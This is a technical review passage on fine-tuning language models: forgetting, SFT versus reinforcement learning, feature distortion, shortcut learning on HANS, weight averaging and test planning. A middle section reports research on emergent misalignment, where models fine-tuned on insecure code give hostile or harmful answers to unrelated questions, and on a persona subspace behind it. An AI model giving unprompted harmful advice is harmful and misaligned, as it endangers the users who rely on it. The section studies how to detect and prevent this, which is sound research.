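Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the fragility to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining. A lower rate lets a model settle where the loss is sharper, so small changes to the weights raise the loss more. For SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining. Sharpness stayed flat during that time, then rose steeply when the rate began to fall, and forgetting after fine-tuning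 jumped at the same point.

That timing is suggestive, but the team acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. The length of pretraining may also matter. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and those trained on more tokens were still more fragile. But a longer run also spends more steps at low rates, so this doesn't fully separate the two causes. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a higher peak learning rate and a shorter final decay both improved the balance between learning a new task and forgetting, even when the higher rate made the base model slightly worse.

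### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than SFT. Chen and colleagues trained chat models on one task at a time and measured the average drop on the others, which included mathematics and safety tests. The SFT models learned from correct answers written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning used GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several of the model's own answers to each prompt. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

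| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
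| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The default learning rate for SFT was 0.0001, which is higher than in most recent recipes and probably exaggerates the contrast. A rate of 0.00001 caused less forgetting, but the models then failed to reach the target accuracy even with more epochs.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain the difference by how far training moves the model's output probabilities. Suppose that a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6, answer B 0.2 and wrong answers 0.2, and that A and B are both correct. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers that the model already gives, so it tends towards 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. SFT on data that always gives B pushes B towards 1. Both models are then always right, but the second has moved much further. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

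KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)],

where π₀ and π are the probabilities before and after training. It is 0.22 for the first model and 1.61 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the correct solution with the smallest divergence.

The divergence predicted forgetting on old tasks, even though it was measured only on the new one. In a small image-labelling experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 to 58% for measures of weight change. The reverse form, KL(π₀‖π), was the best predictor, although the form in the proof reached 93%. In language models, the divergence explained 71%. The team could also test the link directly in the small experiment, because they could calculate which correct labels were closest to the model's existing outputs. SFT on those labels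 caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of target answers matters more than the algorithm.

Chen and colleagues agree that training on the model's own current answers is what protects old abilities, but they report that the link between divergence and forgetting "does not always hold" in their setting. In their experiments, removing the penalty that keeps the model close to the original during reinforcement learning made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions.

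One of their results is hard to fit into the KL account. They fine-tuned models on correct answers that the original model had generated, and this version of SFT also caused severe forgetting. Yet Shenfeld and colleagues proved that such answers follow, of all distributions that are always correct, the one closest to the original model. Training for two epochs on a fixed set of answers at a high learning rate may have moved the models well past that distribution.

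SFT also fits the style of its examples, and *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests that this is a further reason it does more damage, even when every example is correct. In a simple linear model, fitting style alone can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers. But all these comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't show how much of the extra forgetting under SFT is suppression.

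### Reducing forgetting

Before trying to prevent forgetting, a developer can briefly retrain a copy of the model on some old examples and test it on different old examples. If its score recovers quickly, mixing a small amount of old data into the fine-tuning set (data replay) may be enough. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, keeping 20% of the old data restored performance on the earlier task. Without any old data, freezing the bottom layers raised accuracy on the earlier task from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

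Those other methods included penalties on changes to the weights. Luo and colleagues' results suggest why these penalties may work poorly. A pull towards θ₀ protected the representations but did not stop suppression. It makes later recovery easier, but the model's answers may still change. Ordinary weight decay is unlikely to do much harm in a short run, because with a learning rate of 0.00002 and λ = 0.1 it takes about 500,000 steps to have its full effect.

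A lower learning rate helps with the slow loss of abilities. After t steps at learning rate η, the consistent part of the update is proportional to ηt and the noise to η√t, so a quarter of the learning rate with four times as many steps gives the same consistent movement and half the noise. This fits the finding by Rofin and colleagues that models trained at lower rates to the same SFT loss kept more of their general abilities. They recommend the smallest rate that doesn't hurt performance on the new task. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) adjusts the rate during training. It derives a limit on forgetting per step proportional to η times the square root of the training loss, so its method starts with a low rate while the loss is high and raises it as the loss falls.

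Taking fewer steps at a given learning rate also limits the slow loss, but if the model is learning new facts, stopping early can leave it recalling fewer old ones. Palit and colleagues' model recalled the fewest old facts near the start of training, and some that it had stopped recalling returned only as it learned the new ones. A developer should therefore measure old abilities at several checkpoints instead of assuming that the earliest preserves them best.

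If a program can check the answers, the developer can also get the main advantage of reinforcement learning while using SFT. At the start of each epoch, the current model answers the training prompts, and the developer continues SFT on the answers that pass the check. With two Qwen models and two tasks, Chen and colleagues found that this matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task, with little or no forgetting. It takes less compute than generating new answers at every step, but the model must already solve some of the problems to produce correct answers to train on.

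## Testing the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar data

Developers usually score a fine-tuned model on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. This score can be a poor guide to how the model handles text from other sources, which it also receives in use. On such text, a fully fine-tuned model sometimes does worse than a frozen one with a trained output head.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

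Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explained this with a very small model,

f(x) = v·Bx.

The matrix B stands for the pretrained network and turns an input x into features, and v is the output head. Linear probing trains only v, while full fine-tuning trains both. For a training example with correct answer y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

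2(f(x) − y) v xᵀ.

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and the update leaves Bu unchanged. Fine-tuning therefore alters the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves those of other inputs unchanged. The head adapts to the altered features but must also work with the unaltered ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

Suppose an input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and B reduces them to one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. The correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the true weights are w = (2, 2). Pretraining produced b = (1, 1), which is right except for its scale. Every fine-tuning example has x₂ = 0.

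Linear probing only has to find the scale. It arrives at v = 2, which gives the right answer for every input, including those with x₂ ≠ 0. Fine-tuning from v = 0 raises both v and b₁. With very small steps, v grows in proportion to b₁ and b₁ grows in proportion to v, so v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1. Training ends when vb₁ = 2. Substituting b₁² = v² + 1 gives

v²(v² + 1) = 4,

so v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. Since b₂ is still 1, the learned weights are (2, 1.25). The model makes no errors on data like its training set, but for the input (0, 1) it returns 1.25 instead of 2.

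| Method | Final v | Final b | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Fine-tuning from v = 0 | 1.25 | (1.60, 1) | (2, 1.25) |
| Fine-tuning from v = 1 | 1.41 | (1.41, 1) | (2, 1.41) |
| Fine-tuning from v = 3 | 2.91 | (0.69, 1) | (2, 2.91) |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |

Stopping early doesn't help a run that starts at v = 0, because the second learned weight always equals v, which climbs from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2. Starting from the probed head helps because the training error is already zero, so no weights need to change. Kumar and colleagues recommend this two-step method of linear probing followed by full fine-tuning.

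Fine-tuning works better when the pretrained features are wrong in directions that the training data cover. If pretraining had found b = (1, 0.8) and the training data varied along both axes, no value of v could turn b into (2, 2), but fine-tuning could correct b.

The proof covers two-layer linear networks trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the pretrained features are nearly right for both familiar and unfamiliar data, and that the unfamiliar data extend in directions missing from the training set. Under these assumptions, as the features approach perfection, the out-of-distribution error of probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning must produce errors in some of the missing directions, but not necessarily in all of them.

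### Results on images

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained on six datasets and used ten others to measure out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, average of 6 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Out-of-distribution, average of 10 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (close copy of the training data) | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
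| DomainNet (sketches to photographs and paintings) | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW (satellite images from other continents) | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |

Probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution sets. Fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were collected in nearly the same way as the original data. Most of the seven-point average gap comes from three sets with differences of about 18 to 24 points. On DomainNet, which has the largest difference, fine-tuning was also less accurate in-distribution (84.5% against 89.4%), so that result shows no trade-off between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data.

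Other tests support parts of the theory. Even when the team chose the learning rate and stopping point by out-of-distribution accuracy, that accuracy averaged 61.3% for fine-tuning and 67.1% for probing. When they switched to a pretrained network with weaker features, fine-tuning did better than probing on unfamiliar animal images, 71% to 66%, as the theory predicts.

The measured distortion fits the linear model less well. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted and as in BERT, but the difference is only 11%, whereas the linear model predicts no movement at all in directions missing from the fine-tuning data. In a real network, inputs share most of their processing, so training on some of them changes the features of nearly all. Linear probing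 before fine-tuning cut both distances by more than 90%.

### Probing first in a language model

Kumar and colleagues attribute the problem to a randomly initialized head, so the closest match among language models is an encoder with a new classification head. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, trained RoBERTa-base on 3,000 Amazon reviews and tested it on three other sentiment datasets. The table gives average accuracy over five seeds.

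| Method | Amazon (in-distribution) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 |

Linear probing did worse than full fine-tuning on all three unfamiliar datasets, the reverse of the usual result on images. Linear probing before full fine-tuning raised accuracy by about one point on two datasets and lowered it slightly on the third. These differences are no larger than the typical spread between random seeds, so they are weak evidence that the two-step method makes language models more robust. LoRA did best on two of the three datasets.

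Fine-tuning after probing preserved the features, moving them by only 1.9 to 2.5 units on the four datasets, compared with 17 to 19 when fine-tuning started from a random head. This eightfold reduction in movement changed accuracy by a point or less, which suggests that distorting the features was not the main cause of errors on unfamiliar reviews. Some of the reduction came from the second stage's learning rate, which was ten times lower.

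Tomihari and Sato give another reason the features move less. In a linearised version of training, the features change in proportion to the head's weights and the remaining prediction errors, while the resulting change in the scores grows with the square of the head's weights. Probing shrinks the errors and makes the head much larger, raising its norm from about 1 to 120 on the Amazon data. A small change in the features is then enough to change a prediction.

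A large head can also make the model overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence band was 64 points after the two-step method, compared with 53 after ordinary fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant chosen on validation data, reduced the gaps to 14 and 26 points respectively without changing any predicted label.

Starting with a probe takes little compute and seems to do little harm. On eight standard tasks, the two-step method scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on five, lower on two and the same on one. The method is worth trying for an encoder, but a developer still has to test the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar text.

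### Shortcuts that an ordinary test set misses

A model can also fail on sentences made entirely of familiar words. If a simple rule gives the right answer for nearly all the training examples, training does little to favour a better one. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to detect three such shortcuts in models trained on MultiNLI. In each example below, the shortcut wrongly predicts that the conclusion follows.

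| Shortcut | Accepts any conclusion that is | Premise | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Built from words in the premise | The lawyer thanked the banker. | The banker thanked the lawyer. |
| Subsequence | An unbroken run of words in the premise | The banker beside the lawyer laughed. | The lawyer laughed. |
| Constituent | A complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the lawyer laughed, the banker left. | The lawyer laughed. |

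These rules usually give the right answer on MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. A model can get those right with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever it finds that pattern.

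The smaller BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI but 0% on HANS pairs that swap the subject and object, where guessing would give 50%. It did better on some other types of pairs, scoring 49% on those with clauses that follow "if", for example. Human experts averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76% and were almost equally accurate whether or not the conclusion followed, so they weren't using the same shortcuts as BERT.

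BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, since other research had found that it could distinguish subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the training data did not clearly show how this information bears on inference. To test this, they added 30,000 examples of the HANS types to the training set, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

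Some of that improvement may come from learning the templates. When the team left certain types of example out of the added data, BERT handled some of them well and failed completely on others. It scored 0% on passive sentences whose conclusion followed, probably because the conclusion didn't follow in any of the passive examples in the added data.

Failure on HANS also depends on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the output head's random initial weights and the order of the examples. The HANS rows below cover sentence pairs that share words but where the first sentence does not imply the second.

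| Test | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6 | about 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, all overlap types | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Added prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Passive premise | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The 100 fine-tuned models would look interchangeable on an ordinary test set. On average, a pair of them agreed on 93% of the MultiNLI labels. But one model might never detect that swapping subject and object changes a sentence's meaning, while another detected it two times out of three.

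Choosing the run with the best validation score is unlikely to help. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller BERT 1,000 times on the paraphrase task MRPC. The top 15% of runs on the validation set scored only 0.09 percentage points above average on the test set, so most of their apparent advantage came from luck with the validation examples. The differences on HANS are far too large to explain this way, because its overlap category has 5,000 examples, which would normally limit sampling error to less than one percentage point.

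The better and worse runs seem to be different kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a 2022 study of the same 100 models, in which Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that relied on overlap and those that generalised better lay in separate basins (regions of low loss in weight space), with higher loss between them.

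Larger models can learn the same shortcut if the data encourage it. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI and then on artificial examples generated by a second copy of the model. When they used a deliberately biased set, in which every entailed pair followed the overlap rule and no other pair did, accuracy on the hard HANS cases fell towards zero. An unbiased sample of the artificial data did small and inconsistent damage, probably because overlap indicated entailment only slightly more often there (about 92% of the time) than in MultiNLI (90%).

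If the shortcuts in a dataset are unknown, the developer has to find them first. *UNMASK* (2026) proposes candidate shortcuts, checks them statistically, and then trains BERT in combination with a model that uses only those shortcuts, so that learning them too would barely improve the combined predictions. Accuracy on the hard overlap cases rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, while MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.7%. The method reduced reliance on the shortcut, but by an unpredictable amount, since the 54.3% is an average of three runs with a spread of 19 points.

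### New rules for an old task

A model can also learn a shortcut when its instructions never change in training. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules changed at test time. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule every time. In a navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The table gives success rates in the card game and accuracy per step in navigation, both under the new rules.

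| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rules in all four cases, and SFT made it worse. But in the card game, the improvement was only about three points, and the model still failed most of the time. Reinforcement learning also started from a model already trained with some SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary for a stable answer format.

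Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training data always used the words "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the moves. At test time, the prompt instructed the models to use numbers, letters or symbols instead. Early in SFT the models followed the new instructions, but their success rate soon collapsed, in most cases to nearly zero.

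To find out whether the models had lost the skill or were ignoring the new instructions, the team ran a test in which the prompt still asked for numbers but the scoring accepted only the words used in the training data. The models succeeded about as often as on the original Sokoban task, so they could still solve the puzzles but were answering in the vocabulary of their training data.

Lin and colleagues remedied this by varying the instructions. For each training example, they replaced the names of the four moves with random words and defined those words in the prompt, so the model had to use the definitions to choose the right answer. Performance with unseen names improved greatly, success in the fake test collapsed, and accuracy on the original task stayed high. Varying the values of the face cards had a similar effect.

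SFT on answers alone transferred badly to harder puzzles with larger grids, extra boxes or five-card hands. Adding worked reasoning to the training examples improved transfer markedly. With both varied prompts and worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat the reinforcement-learning baselines on these two tasks. But the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the team had first trained with reinforcement learning on each task, so this version of SFT benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning.

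Reinforcement learning has also done better than SFT outside games. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that it did so consistently in legal translation, and cites a medical study in which it scored eight points higher on out-of-distribution questions. But *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that such comparisons differ in training length and in whether the examples include long reasoning. Many also measure forgetting, which doesn't show how well a newly learned skill transfers. The results support preferring reinforcement learning when the SFT data are uniform, but they don't show that SFT can teach only memorised answers.

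### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also have unwanted effects on tasks unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. The model may give harmful advice that nobody asked for, which a weakened tendency to refuse would not explain.

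The vulnerable code alone was not enough to cause the broad misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, which gave the assistant a legitimate reason to write it. The model had evidently learned something about the kind of assistant that would answer a given request with such code.

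According to the 2026 work, fine-tuning draws on a pattern that already exists in the original model. It found a small set of directions in the hidden states, shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training data, and interpreted them as a persona. If the columns of P are perpendicular directions of length 1, the edit

h ← h − PPᵀh

removes that part of a hidden state h. Applying it throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%, rising with the amount added.

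Adding the pattern tests whether it can cause the behaviour, and removing it tests whether fine-tuning needs it. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation between hidden states and harmful answers. The explanation also fits other cases in which fine-tuning reuses existing features. But applying the same projection to the weight gradients left the rate almost unchanged at 26.6%, presumably because the weights can change in other ways that still produce the harmful pattern in the hidden states.

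*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning varied across questions. The original model's hidden states for a test question could predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. The paper also tested different learning-rate schedules, but found no clear way to improve broad behaviour at a similar training loss.

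*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect appears across model families and sizes, and even with rank-1 adapters, so it does not require full fine-tuning. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow data generalise so widely. Reported rates depend strongly on the test questions, and different fine-tuned models can be misaligned in different ways. A rate of 27.7% on one set of questions therefore does not estimate how often a model would cause harm in ordinary use.

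### Averaging with the pretrained weights

If fine-tuning improves the target task but hurts performance elsewhere, a developer can try a model between the two checkpoints:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ(fine-tuned).

Setting α to 0 gives the pretrained model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between scale down the whole weight update, which had mixed results in one small chat model. Scaling requires no further training, and the resulting model is no larger or slower than the original.

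Wortsman and colleagues (2021) averaged the weights of image models from before fine-tuning with those from after, which reduced the trade-off between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data. Kumar and colleagues cite this concurrent work and considered the method promising for their own datasets, but did not test it on them.

The two-number example shows how averaging can help. The probed model has v = 2 and b = (1, 1), and the fine-tuned one has v = 1.25 and b = (1.60, 1). Averaging them gives v of about 1.62 and b = (1.30, 1), so the learned weights are roughly (2.11, 1.62). This reduces the fine-tuned model's error along the unfamiliar axis from 0.75 to 0.38 but introduces an error of 0.11 on familiar data. The probed model is perfect in this example, so there is no reason to average. In practice, a developer would consider averaging when the fine-tuned model is better at the task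 and the pretrained one is better elsewhere.

The pretrained and fine-tuned models both need a working output head before their weights are averaged. If the pretrained model had v = 0, as at the start of ordinary fine-tuning, the halfway model would have weights of about (0.81, 0.62) and be wrong everywhere. A decoder already has a usable output layer, but an encoder with a new head needs probing first. Averaging can also fail if the loss rises between the two sets of weights. This is a particular risk when a developer averages separate fine-tuning runs, since the BERT models that generalised differently on HANS lay in different basins.

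Averaging has also not been proven to cure emergent misalignment. In the persona experiments, editing the weights after fine-tuning left the harmful tendency in place. The averaged model needs the same tests as any other fine-tuned model, whatever the value of α.

### A short test plan

Testing should start with the training data, before any fine-tuning. The developer lists what stays constant across the examples, such as the wording of the instructions or the source of the texts, and which simple clues go with each label. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) describes earlier studies that suggest two quick checks for tasks with sentence pairs. The first is to give a classifier only the second sentence of each pair. It should not score far above chance, but on MultiNLI it does, partly because words such as "not" often indicate a contradiction. The second is to scramble the words, which should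 change many of a model's answers, but fine-tuned models often keep the same label.

Each feature on the list then gets a small test set in which that feature changes. The suspected shortcut should give the right answer on some examples and the wrong answer on others, with the two groups scored separately. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 50% on a balanced test, which looks like guessing, but separate scores show 100% on the entailment examples and 0% on the rest. Newly written examples are best, because the pretraining data may include public benchmarks. For a chatbot, the tests should also include instructions with new names, formats and rules.

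Researchers should run the same tests on the pretrained model, or on a linear probe trained on its representations. Without that comparison, a low score could mean either that fine-tuning damaged the model or that the test is hard.

For a small model, the developer should fine-tune with several seeds and report the spread in scores. On the subject–object swaps, the standard deviation across BERT runs was 17 points, so the average of five runs would still have a standard error of about 8 points. More test examples wouldn't reduce that uncertainty. If repeated runs cost too much, the results apply only to the checkpoint tested, and the tests should be repeated after any retraining.

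Testing a chat model also requires asking it questions unrelated to its fine-tuning task, before and after training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures the change in eight kinds of harmful behaviour and compares each harmful training set with a similar but harmless one. It reports ability, coherence and refusals separately, so that a model that has merely become incoherent does not count as misaligned.

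If the developer uses any of these results to choose the learning rate, the seed or the value of α, the final estimate has to come from other data. The developer should therefore leave at least one unfamiliar dataset unused until the model is finished.
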